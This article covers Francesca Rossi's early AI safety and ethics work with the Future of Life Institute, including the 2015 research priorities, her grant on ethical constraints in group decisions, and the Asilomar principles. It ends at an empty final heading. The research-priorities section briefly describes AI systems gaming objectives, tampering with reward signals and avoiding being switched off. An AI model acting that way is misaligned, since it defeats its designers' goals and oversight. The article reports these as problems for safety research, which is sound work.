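# Francesca Rossi and the early AI safety work of the Future of Life Institute

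## How did Rossi come to work with the Future of Life Institute, and what did she do in 2015?

Francesca Rossi is an Italian computer scientist and, according to IBM Research's *Francesca Rossi*, the company's Global Leader for Responsible AI and AI Governance. Much of her work since 2015 has been in AI ethics, which deals with the moral and social effects of AI systems in use, such as bias, privacy, transparency and lost jobs. She also had an early part in the neighbouring field of AI safety, whose researchers want to keep AI systems, including ones more capable than people, under control and beneficial. She began this work in January 2015 with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI. Rossi was then a professor at the University of Padova, spending a year at Harvard, and had not yet joined IBM.

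### The institute and the safety community

FLI was less than a year old, having been founded in March 2014 according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Future of Life Institute*. *The Future of AI* (2015), FLI's booklet of biographies for the people attending its first conference, includes its five founders: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, who did research on autism and child development at Boston University. The University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) described FLI as a volunteer organisation that sought to reduce existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Its focus at the time was human-level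 AI.

The AI safety community of those years was small, and much of it worked at three places. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley did mathematical research on aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. The philosopher Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence*, on AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, had come out in 2014. Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge and also gave money to MIRI and Bostrom's institute. Many people in the community were philosophers or mathematicians, and several were still students. If they wanted AI researchers more broadly to work on their problems, they needed allies who were respected in computer science.

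### Rossi's standing in the field

Rossi researched constraint reasoning (finding solutions that respect a set of restrictions, as in drawing up a timetable), how to represent people's preferences in a computer, systems of several interacting agents, and computational social choice, which studies how to combine many individuals' preferences into one collective decision, for instance by voting. She had been president of the international association for constraint programming. By the time she went to FLI's conference in January 2015, she was president of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), one of the field's leading conferences, and associate editor in chief of the *Journal of AI Research*. She and Sonia Chernova also chaired a new committee on the impact of AI and ethical issues at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a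 scientific society.

Rossi's interest in AI ethics was fairly recent, by her own account. IBM (2020) wrote in a profile of its 2020 Fellows that she took leave from her full professorship, at the height of a 22-year academic career, to spend a year at Harvard's Radcliffe Institute among scholars in the arts and humanities. Rossi said in the profile that her conversations with them "motivated my thinking about ethical questions in artificial intelligence". She said much the same in an interview with the Carnegie Council (2022), recalling that when she was in academia, computer scientists thought about computer science and sociologists about sociology, and that a year with people "who were not my peers" was very important to her. She gave both accounts well after she moved into corporate AI ethics, and people tend to remember turning points as neater than they were, but the accounts fit the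 dates.

During her Radcliffe year, Rossi was also in the same city as Tegmark, who taught at MIT, and Krakovna. This probably helped, though her positions at IJCAI and AAAI would have made her an obvious person for FLI to approach anyway.

### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the aim was to identify promising research directions that could help maximise the benefits of AI while avoiding pitfalls. The organisers excluded journalists and promised that nobody's talks or statements would be shared outside the conference without that person's permission. Tallinn, FLI and CSER provided funding and organisational support.

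Rossi was one of eleven people on the scientific organising committee. The others were Tegmark, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, three founders of the AI company DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell, Bart Selman and Murray Shanahan. She was the only woman and the only member with a post in continental Europe, and FLI listed her under Padova. A separate team, mostly FLI's founders and volunteers, handled local arrangements. How the committee divided its work is unclear, so crediting Rossi with any particular session or invitation would be speculative.

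The guests were an odd mixture for the time. Nearly eighty people appear in the group photograph and its caption, among them Google's general counsel, a former consumer-protection chief from the US Federal Trade Commission, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, Elon Musk, and most of the better-known safety researchers. After a morning of overview talks, the programme had four long sessions:

- **The economy.** What could people do now to reap AI's economic gains while limiting damage to the labour market?
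- **Human-level AI.** Will anyone create it, when, and by what route: engineering, emulation of a whole brain, or something else?
- **An intelligence explosion.** Could AI systems improve themselves in a rapid, sustained run, what would follow, and could anyone contain or steer the result?
- **Law and ethics.** Who is liable when an autonomous system does harm, and how should the law treat military and financial systems?

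Rossi sat on the panel for the session on human-level AI, with Joscha Bach, Richard Mallah and Richard Sutton, after short talks by Hassabis, Dileep George and Tom Mitchell. The organisers left three topics for the afternoon: what would happen once human-level AI existed, whether it would have goals, and ethics. The afternoon session was on an intelligence explosion, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk, and Rossi was not on its panel. She was not on the panel about law and ethics either, which is a little surprising because she was co-chair of AAAI's ethics committee.

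Rossi's place on a panel about timing does not show that she doubted the more dramatic scenarios, since Selman, a mainstream computer scientist like her, spoke in the session on them. Because of the confidentiality rule, the published programme lists her panel but not what she argued.

### The open letter and the research priorities

The conference's main public product was an open letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced it on 11 January with over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers as signatories. Thousands more soon signed. The full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories observed that AI research was progressing steadily and that its effect on society would probably grow. They recommended more research to make increasingly capable systems robust and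 beneficial, and said some of it could start at once. They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask anyone to stop or slow down.

That mildness explains why such a range of people signed. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI. Guruduth Banavar and Grady Booch of IBM also signed, some time before Rossi became their colleague. A signature on such a text is good evidence that the person thought the research worth doing, but it reveals little about how worried they were.

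The signatories pointed to an attached document for concrete research topics. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted it under the title *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*. Daniel Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute. The drafters used "beneficial" to mean good for society and "robust" to mean that the benefits are guaranteed, or, as they put it more plainly, "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

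Their short-term list began outside computer science. In economics, they wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and with what effect on wages. In law, they asked how to handle liability for self-driving cars. If the cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits. Within computer science, they named four kinds of work, and they used the same four headings in their long-term list.

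*Verification* means proving that a system has certain formal properties. Programmers had already done this for seL4, the core of an operating system, by checking it mathematically against its specification. An AI system is harder to verify because it acts in surroundings that its designer only partly knows. In the long term, a system might also rewrite itself many times. Verifying it would then require each version to prove that the next one reasons soundly, but Gödel's incompleteness results prevent a sufficiently powerful formal system from doing this in the obvious way for another of similar strength.

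*Validity* is about systems that pass every formal check and still behave badly. A verification theorem shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. It can mislead users if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong thing to ask for. The paper's example, taken from Russell and Norvig's textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly emptying its container on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designer should have asked for a clean floor. No proof catches this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to test ψ against.

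For very capable systems, the same trouble becomes the problem of value alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour fit the values of the people it serves or affects. Writing those values out by hand looked hopeless to the drafters, because even a literal rendering of a body of law was far beyond anyone's ability in 2015. Such a rendering would also work badly, since legislators assume that people will interpret the law flexibly. Training by reward was also flawed, because a sophisticated system might learn to tamper with the reward signal. The drafters therefore suggested research on systems that infer what people want, either from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning) or through other models of how people choose (preference learning). This research was the item on the long-term list closest to Rossi's own speciality.

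In the short term, *security* meant protecting AI systems from hackers. In the long term, it also meant building "containers" for systems that might misbehave. *Control* meant, in the short term, problems such as a safe handover between a self-driving car and its driver. The long-term worry was that a system with a task to finish has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. Researchers call a system that does not try to avoid being switched off "corrigible", and the drafters thought that work on such systems looked tractable.

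Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that the long-term list was worth funding even if the chance of AI surpassing people at most cognitive tasks was merely non-negligible, just as a homeowner buys insurance without expecting a fire. They noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933. But they also quoted an AAAI panel of 2008–09 that had been sceptical, overall, about an intelligence explosion, and some of those closest to the letter expressed similar views in public. Selman complained to Popular Science, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence*, that the popular press had seized on superintelligence and AI taking over. He said this was one angle but "it's not that big of a worry for us", though he would not rule out the possibility.

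Rossi signed the letter, giving her affiliation as "Padova & Harvard", but there is no sign that she drafted it. She did not draft the priorities document either. In a footnote to that document, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark credited Mallah and János Kramár with major input and thanked seventeen people, including Rossi, for valuable feedback. They also cited her AAAI committee as an example of work on professional ethics.

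The impression that Rossi helped write the letter may come from a citation. AAAI's journal *AI Magazine* printed the letter at the end of 2015 as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It had nearly 7,000 signatories by press time, and the journal printed the earliest names in the order in which people had signed, with Rossi fifth. The recommended citation on the journal's page lists the first ten signatories, from Russell to Scott Phoenix, as authors. Scholars who use that citation will credit Rossi as an author only because she signed early.

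### The advisory board and Musk's gift

Rossi's formal role at FLI began the same month, when she joined its scientific advisory board. Jesse Galef (2015) announced this in the institute's *January 2015 Newsletter* and introduced her by mentioning her research field, her presidency of IJCAI and her editorial post. The newsletter came out on 1 February, but she must have joined by mid-January, because FLI was already using her name then.

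Musk gave $10 million for a worldwide research programme on keeping AI beneficial, which FLI would run. Hallie Siegel posted the news on the robotics site Robohub on 15 January. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said in Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. The announcement described FLI as a non-profit "whose scientific advisory board includes AI-researchers Stuart Russell and Francesca Rossi". FLI's president, Tegmark, was a cosmologist, and its other founders were not well-known AI researchers either. Since it was about to hand out millions of dollars for computer science, it had good reason to put forward Russell, co-author of the standard textbook, and Rossi, president of a leading conference. Applications opened on 22 January to AI researchers and to people in economics, law,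 ethics and policy who worked on AI, and Rossi later won one of the grants.

It is harder to say what the seat required of her, since Galef mentioned no duties, term or pay. Some board members contributed more than their names. Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek had published an article together in 2014 on the dangers of superintelligent machines. Nothing similar connects Rossi to the board's work in 2015, so it is safest to treat the seat as a public endorsement that may also have involved giving advice.

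Rossi kept her advisory seat for years. A biography from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists the seat when she was at IBM and on leave from Padova. A March 2022 version of the encyclopedia article on FLI still included her. The Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists the five founders as its board of directors, so Rossi's absence from that group doesn't show whether she is still an adviser. It is unclear whether her seat has ended, and if so, when.

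### The weapons letter and the move to IBM

In July 2015 Rossi signed a second FLI-backed letter, which was more political than January's because it called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Tegmark (2015) reported in *Open letter on AI weapons* that Russell and Toby Walsh announced the letter at that year's IJCAI conference in Buenos Aires. Stop Killer Robots (2015), a campaign for such a ban, listed Rossi among the notable signatories.

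That list still gave her affiliation as "Padova & Harvard". Her biography for a 2026 event, SNF Nostos' *Francesca Rossi*, says she moved to IBM in 2015 but doesn't name a month. The July listing suggests she moved in the second half of the year, but this is weak evidence because her description there repeats the one on the January letter almost word for word, and someone may have copied it without checking. It does seem secure that the conference, the first letter and the advisory board seat all came while she was an academic, so she already had a public connection with FLI when IBM hired her.

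## What did Rossi's FLI-funded research try to build?

In July 2015 FLI chose 37 teams to receive the first grants from Musk's gift, including one led by Rossi. Her project, "Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems", received $275,000. It dealt with machines that make decisions jointly with people or other machines. Rossi wanted these groups to respect their members' preferences without making unethical choices. She planned to write ethical principles in the formal languages that AI researchers already used for preferences.

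### The grant programme

About 300 teams applied, asking for roughly $100 million, and FLI invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, according to FLI's *AI grant results* (2015). Published totals for the awards differ. The $11 million in FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* combines about $7 million for the 37 teams with $4 million that FLI was keeping for later. FLI's *FLI 2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives $7.1 million for the teams. That is close to the $7,186,000 available, which included $6 million from Musk and $1,186,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that joined because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The individual awards in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, and the report does not explain the gap.

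Rossi's award was the second-largest of the 32 project grants, after Russell's $342,727. (Bostrom's $1.5 million was for a research centre.) Russell and Rossi were the two advisers FLI had named when it announced Musk's gift, so it is fair to ask how it picked the winners. In its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), FLI promised two rounds of screening, confidential review by outside experts, and a panel of scientists whose final ranking would determine the grants. The call had no rule about applicants who advised FLI.

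Open Philanthropy sent representatives to the panel's final meeting and judged that the decisions consistently reflected the quality of the proposals. One of its advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, sat on the panel. Open Philanthropy's judgement is somewhat reassuring, but it was not a disinterested party, since it was paying for part of the programme and let FLI staff review its account before publication. Nothing suggests that Rossi's seat won her the grant, though a published rule on conflicts of interest would have made that easier to show.

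Rossi's team was unusually mixed for a computer science project. Her project slides, *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, list four partners. Joshua Greene of Harvard studied the psychology and neuroscience of moral judgement. John Tasioulas, a philosopher at King's College London, worked on ethics and human rights. K. Brent Venable of Tulane University, like Rossi, specialised in preferences, and Brian Williams of MIT worked on robotics and on scheduling under uncertainty.

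### From preferences to ethics

The fullest statement of the plan is a short paper from a leading AI conference, *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016). It starts from the standard model of a group decision, in which each agent has preferences over the same set of options and a rule combines them into one choice. This model allows the group to choose something terrible if enough members like it.

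A computer first needs a way to store the preferences. If they come in degrees, it can use *soft constraints*, which an option may satisfy to a greater or lesser extent. An ordinary "hard" constraint is the special case with only two levels, satisfied and violated. If people can only say which of two things they prefer, a *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, works better. It consists of statements of the form "if X, I prefer Y to Z, other things being equal".

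Rossi's slides for a 2016 talk, *Moral Preferences*, illustrate a CP-net with a dinner. The diner prefers fish to meat, peaches to strawberries, white wine with fish, and red wine with meat. These four preferences order eight possible meals. To compare two meals, the computer looks for a chain of "worsening flips" from one to the other, each of which changes one feature to a less preferred value. Fish with white wine and peaches ranks above fish with red wine and peaches, because a single flip connects them. But no chain connects fish, red wine and peaches with fish, white wine and strawberries, so the CP-net leaves those two unranked. Mathematicians call an ordering with such gaps a partial order.

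CP-nets are attractive because they are compact. Twenty yes-or-no features make more than a million possible outcomes, too many to rank by hand, but the preference statements in a CP-net may fit on a page. If the features have no circular dependencies, a computer can also find the best outcome quickly by taking the features in order of dependence and giving each its preferred value. Checking whether one arbitrary outcome is preferred to another can be much harder.

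Rossi's central idea was that ethical theories have a structure similar to that of preferences. On her slides, an ethical theory takes in a context and returns a partial order over actions, which she called "not that different from what preferences define". Greene and colleagues proposed hard constraints for the basic ethical "laws", a larger, lower-ranking set of common-sense moral rules whose priorities could vary with context, and a procedure for settling conflicts between the rules. Since a machine rarely knows exactly what its actions will cause, they also proposed *chance constraints*, which cap the probability of breaking a law. For example, a moving car always has some risk of hitting someone, but its designers can require the probability to stay below a chosen number.

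The next step is to merge the two orders. In Rossi's example, one CP-net represents the moral order and another represents the preferences. The moral order has priority, and the preferences apply only where they are consistent with it. She left open which mathematical properties a good merging procedure should have.

### Where the rule enters the vote

With several agents, a voting rule combines their merged orders, and the stage at which ethics is applied can affect the outcome. In an invented example, nine people share a self-driving car with three possible plans: A, the school street at speed; B, the ring road at speed; and C, the school street slowly. Four people rank them A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A. The group uses plurality voting, which counts only first choices. An ethical rule forbids A because it endangers children.

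| When the group applies the rule | Votes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Never | A 4, C 3, B 2 | A |
| After the vote | A 4, C 3, B 2; then it strikes out A | C |
| Before the vote | B 6, C 3 | B |

The rule keeps the car from speeding past the school whether the group applies it before or after the vote, but the timing changes which road the car takes. If the group removes A after the vote, the four people who wanted A have no say in what replaces it. If it removes A before the vote, those four vote for their second choice, B, which wins easily.

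The size of the problem depends on the voting rule, and plurality handles the removal of an option badly. The Copeland rule, which Rossi listed on her slides, compares the options in pairs and picks the one with the best record. B beats A by five to four and C by six to three, so B wins whether or not A is on the ballot.

Greene and colleagues also asked whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent. The car example suggests that this would not work, at least for firm prohibitions, because the other agents could outvote the principle. If a tenth voter represented ethics and ranked the plans B, C, A, then A would still win with four votes, against three each for B and C. Rossi's own diagram of a moral collective decision included ethics in more places. Each agent had an ethical ordering as well as a preference ordering, and the group also had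 shared ethical principles. But she presented it as a research question, and the paper has no algorithm for the complete process and no experiment.

Its authors acknowledged that much was missing. They noted that a seemingly simple rule such as "don't lie" does not refer to machine movements, so a machine must first recognise which acts of communication would be lies. This seemed to them to require something like general intelligence. Even good rules will sometimes produce an unacceptable result or fail to cover a case that nobody foresaw. Aristotle's answer was a judge with the virtue of equity, who corrects the law where it fails, and the authors wanted to work out how a machine might do the same.

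They also drew on Greene's research into the well-known dilemma of whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Different parts of the brain appear to produce two responses, an emotional "don't kill" and a calculated "save the most lives", and a further process appears to select between them. They suggested that a machine might likewise be designed to start with simple rules and learn when to rely on its own calculations of harms and benefits. The brain evidence does not show that the human process gives the right answers.

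The paper won a prize in a competition for "Blue Sky" ideas, a better fit than a prize for results. When Open Philanthropy reviewed the whole programme after eighteen months, it had become more worried that grantees might be relabelling work they would have done anyway, though it named no projects. Rossi's project was open to some suspicion of this, because she already worked on soft constraints, CP-nets and voting. But the earlier interests she described in *Great Innovative Idea* (Wright, 2016) ranged from logic programming to preference aggregation and did not include ethics. The grant seems to have led her to apply existing tools to a question that was new to her.

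### The talk at MIRI

In 2016 Rossi presented the idea to the AI safety community in her "Moral Preferences" talk. She gave it at a colloquium series that MIRI held in Berkeley with Bostrom's institute from 27 May to 17 June (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*).

Much of the talk followed the conference paper, but she was more explicit about the difficulties. Getting people to state their preferences is already hard, and getting them to state a moral ordering seemed to her "even more elusive". Writing rules from the top down works only in very narrow domains, while a machine that learns from the bottom up, by watching people, could miss basic principles. She also asked how anyone could prove that a machine-learning system would never do wrong.

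Her examples were household robots, cars and medical advice systems. A robot butler, for instance, should not cook the cat when the fridge is empty. The slides don't mention systems that resist being switched off or that rewrite themselves, which were central worries for her hosts. She came closest to their concerns when she asked whether narrow AI systems can be moral or whether morality requires artificial general intelligence. Rossi and MIRI were both working on value alignment, but she started from decisions that machines would soon be making.

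### Measuring the distance from ethics

In the talk, Rossi also took up the economist Amartya Sen's 1974 argument that morality requires judging preferences themselves. She proposed to make this measurable by defining a distance between a person's preference ordering and a moral one, an idea that shaped her next few years of work.

In *CPMetric*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) used a distance that compares how two CP-nets order every pair of possible outcomes. A pair adds 0 if both CP-nets order it the same way or neither ranks it, 1 if they order it in opposite ways, and a penalty *p* of at least 0.5 but less than 1 if only one ranks it. Seven yes-or-no features give 128 outcomes and 8,128 pairs, and each extra feature roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate the distance from the compact CP-nets, and it was faster and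 more accurate than the best earlier approximation.

In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) explained how a machine might use the distance between the user's CP-net and an ethical one. If the distance is below a threshold, the machine follows the user's preferences. Otherwise, it works down the user's preference ordering until it reaches a decision within a second threshold of the ethical ones. Rossi and Mattei called a system that stays within such limits "ethically bounded".

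This is looser than the hard "laws" of the original proposal. The distance gives every pair equal weight, so a user whose preferences are fine except in one rare and terrible case could pass the first test. And if a neural network only estimates the distance, nobody can be certain the machine has stayed within the boundary.

### Learning the boundary from examples

Alongside the CP-net approach, Rossi and Mattei developed one in which the machine learns its limits. In *Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (2018), for instance, a film recommender learns from parents' examples what their children may watch, and a setting controls how much weight the system gives those limits relative to high ratings.

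The clearest experiment used the video game Pac-Man. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018, with Rossi as last author) treated eating ghosts as wrong, although the game awards 200 points for it. The program had to infer this rule from 100 demonstrations. The researchers trained one policy to maximise the score and another to follow the values implied by the demonstrations, then ran each for 100 games. The first averaged 1,675.86 points. The second averaged 1,268.52 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum possible score without eating ghosts was about 1,370.

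A third component, the "orchestrator", chose between the two policies at every step. It learned to maximise a weighted sum of the demonstrated values (weight λ) and the game's points (weight 1 − λ). The program ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or less and almost none when it was above 0.22. At moderate values of λ, it learned to play for points until the ghosts became edible and then switch to the cautious policy. An observer could see which policy was in use at any moment.

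The result is neat, but the setting was easy. The researchers did not collect demonstrations from people. They generated them with a program that they had penalised heavily for eating ghosts, and added 3 per cent random moves to imitate human error. The learning algorithm had only four features to weigh, and one was the number of ghosts eaten, so it could easily identify what the demonstrations avoided. In ordinary life nobody supplies such a short list of things that might be wrong. Behaviour also changed suddenly around λ = 0.22, so a designer who set the weight slightly wrong could make a well-behaved system behave badly.

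### When people break rules

A later study with Rossi returned to whether CP-nets can represent moral judgement. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked 407 people about jumping a queue and kept 301 of them after attention checks. The 25 scenarios were set in a deli, an airport and a bathroom. In one, a customer who has dropped a spoon wants a new one without queuing again.

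Participants' approval varied by degrees across the scenarios, and they did not apply a simple rule. Even "you may jump the queue if you don't want its main service" did not explain the pattern. Of the estimates they made about each case, the one most strongly related to their verdicts was what would happen if everyone in that situation did the same.

Rossi had asked at MIRI whether existing frameworks would need adapting, and Awad and colleagues concluded that preference structures did. A CP-net does not represent the facts of a situation or a person's estimates of the consequences, so they added both and called the result a SEP-net (for scenario, evaluation and preference). They used the survey to work out which variables depend on which, but did not show that a SEP-net can predict judgements about new cases.

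### Who writes the principles?

This work leaves open whose ethics to build into the machine. Rossi and Mattei raised this problem themselves, noting that principles differ between cultures and change over time, and that human values may not suit machines that lack guilt and empathy. They wanted scientific societies to lead a discussion that would include consumer groups, civil society and policymakers. That is a reasonable way to begin, but these groups will disagree, and someone will then have to combine their moral orderings. That is another voting problem, this time without an agreed ethical order to take priority.

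A system that learns from people still depends on human choices, since parents choose the film examples and a designer sets λ. The queue study describes what 301 online participants thought acceptable, and it explicitly distinguishes this from what is right.

### Explicit rules and language models

The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, which get most of their values from training text and human feedback. Rossi's line of work is now found mainly in research papers. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) still cites her team's work on learned distances. *Modeling and Learning Ethical Principles for Group Decision Support Systems*, a later project, adopted the aim of ethically bounded group decisions.

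Language models can often recognise a lie or a threat from an ordinary description, which eases one of the difficulties that Greene and colleagues described. They also give familiar answers to moral puzzles without a moral CP-net. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would divert a runaway trolley to save more lives, but only one would push a man off a footbridge to do so.

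It is less clear that large language models have a stable moral ordering, which Rossi's method needs before it can merge anything. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) sets out a test that compares seven moral principles in all 21 possible pairs. It checks, for example, whether a model that puts loyalty above fairness and fairness above authority also puts loyalty above authority. The paper argues that researchers should establish that a model has such an ordering before they ask whether its judgements match human ones.

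*Right vs. Right* (2024) offers some evidence that written principles still help. It found that stating explicitly which value should win guided language models better than giving examples of the desired choices. But leading models of that year gave the same answer only 60 to 80 per cent of the time when the researchers reworded a question. A hard constraint in Rossi's sense removes an option whatever the wording, while a written principle only makes a language model less likely to choose it. A developer could have the model describe each situation and leave the prohibitions to a separate program, but that program would catch a violation only if the model had described it correctly.

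## What did Rossi endorse in the Asilomar AI Principles, and how did she read them?

Eighteen months after winning her grant, Rossi presented the work at FLI's second conference, Beneficial AI 2017, at the Asilomar conference grounds in California in early January. The guests also voted on a list of principles for AI. FLI published the 23 that passed as the Asilomar AI Principles, and Rossi signed them. In an interview later that month, she interpreted several of them in ways that differ from their wording.

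### The conference and the vote

Rossi had more to do at Asilomar than in Puerto Rico. The programme, which Conn (2017) published as *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists her as one of seven members of the scientific organising committee, all of whom had served in 2015. At the two-day workshop for grant recipients that opened the event, she spoke in a session on value learning (how machines might learn what people value) alongside Russell and Owain Evans of Bostrom's institute. She also sat on the AI and ethics panel on the last morning of the main conference. She had no listed part in the session "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", where Bostrom, Tallinn and Legg gave talks and Musk joined a panel.

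*A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), describes how the principles were developed. The FLI team read existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it. It then surveyed the guests before they arrived and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft, adding new principles and sometimes writing competing versions of existing ones. Finally, FLI surveyed all the guests on every version and kept the 23 principles that at least 90 per cent supported.

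The 90 per cent threshold was high, but FLI had chosen the voters. The threshold also probably favoured loose wording, because people agree more easily on a sentence that each can interpret in their own way. The FLI team named no individual drafters, so Rossi's place on the committee is not evidence that she wrote any of the text.

### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three groups. Five principles are about research: for example, its goal should be "beneficial intelligence", and teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Thirteen are about ethics and values, including safety, privacy, human control, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The last five are about longer-term issues:

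19. *Capability Caution.* People do not agree on how capable AI can become, so nobody should make "strong assumptions" about where its abilities will stop.
20. *Importance.* Advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care and resources. (FLI quoted this one in its 2023 letter calling for a pause.)
21. *Risks.* People must plan for and reduce the risks of AI, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact.
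22. *Recursive Self-Improvement.* Strict safety and control measures must apply to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number.
23. *Common Good.* Developers should build superintelligence only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization".

These principles go further than the 2015 open letter, which mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence. A sceptic could still sign them, because none includes a date or probability and the last two apply only if someone sets out to build such systems. Principle 21 is the most demanding because it uses the term "expected impact". This normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a person who thinks extinction very unlikely might still have to take it seriously. By signing, Rossi accepted that these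 risks deserved attention, but not that they were likely or close.

### Why she signed

Ariel Conn interviewed Rossi for FLI, which published *Francesca Rossi Interview* on 26 January 2017 and introduced her as an IBM research scientist on leave from Padova. Rossi said the conference had shown how much people from very different disciplines agreed. She said the principles "were already there" but nobody had written them down, and she thought putting them in writing would help guide the community.

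She also spoke of "signing at least the principles that basically everybody unanimously agreed on". She probably meant the whole list, since every principle on it had passed the 90 per cent vote, though "at least" could mean that she had reservations about some of them.

Rossi most liked the days of the event devoted to research. She thought one of FLI's main accomplishments was to make clear that AI researchers could do concrete technical work on these subjects and publish scientific papers about it. She had a personal stake in that view, because she was one of the researchers FLI was paying to do such work.

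### The four principles she picked out

Conn asked whether there were individual principles that specifically interested her, and Rossi discussed four.

Rossi called Principle 10, *Value alignment*, "the one closest to my heart". It asks designers of "highly autonomous" systems to make sure that the systems' goals and behaviour align with human values throughout their operation. Rossi agreed with it but wanted it to be "even more general". She thought that alignment was also essential when a system only advises and a human makes the final decision, because the two should work as a real team. For every job and task, people would need to write down the values that matter and then work out how to embed them in the machine, which was the subject of her own research.

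This extends the principle to many more systems. A program that recommends treatments to a doctor is not highly autonomous, but it can still do harm if it gives cost or speed more weight than the doctor would. The principle also refers to "human values" in general, while Rossi wanted the person using the system to be sure that it worked with values "aligned to that person". These can conflict, for instance when the user wants something bad for others. Her research had dealt with this by giving ethical principles priority over preferences, but she did not discuss it here.

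Conn then mentioned Toby Walsh's comment that the principles treated value alignment as a problem for the future when it was already a problem. Rossi agreed completely. She said it needed solving "right now", and "not because we think that there will be some sort of superintelligence". Her clearest difference from many of the researchers she had met through FLI was over the reason to work on alignment, which for them was mainly superintelligence. She did not say that superintelligence was impossible or that others should stop working on it. FLI was evidently comfortable with her wider reading, because it included that part of her answer in its article on the principles. The exchange about superintelligence appears only in the full interview.

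Her reading of *capability caution* is further from the text. The principle is a warning against assuming that AI capabilities will have an upper limit. Rossi answered that she favoured systems that augment human intelligence instead of replacing it, and that "in that respect" she saw no upper limit. She thus read a warning about uncertainty as an optimistic forecast about people and machines working together. She did not address safety researchers' worry that people might be unable to control systems whose capabilities have no known limit.

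Other signatories read the same sentence differently in comments that the Future of Life Institute printed. Roman Yampolskiy, who worked on computer security, thought researchers should assume that AI will become maximally capable and prepare for it. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with the principle but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was an immediate danger. He was much more worried about lost jobs and terrorists using AI.

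Under principle 15, *shared prosperity*, all of humanity should share in the wealth that AI creates. Rossi linked this goal to one way of reaching it, IBM's work on education and retraining, which would help people take advantage of the technology. Retraining may well help, but it does not determine who owns the systems or who receives the profits.

On *personal privacy*, she supported people's right "to own their privacy" and then spoke mostly about companies. She said they should protect their clients' data and be open about how they use it, since people who do not trust them will withhold data that AI systems need. Her IBM colleague Guruduth Banavar focused more on the individual. AI can build a picture of someone's personality from their data, and he called control over that picture a fundamental right.

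Capability caution was the only longer-term principle Rossi discussed. Conn had asked only about the principles that interested her, so her silence on the other four does not imply that she disagreed with them. When Conn asked her to picture a world with advanced, beneficial AI, she replied that the new world was already here and that she did not know whether anyone could predict the far future.

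### Was Puerto Rico so different?

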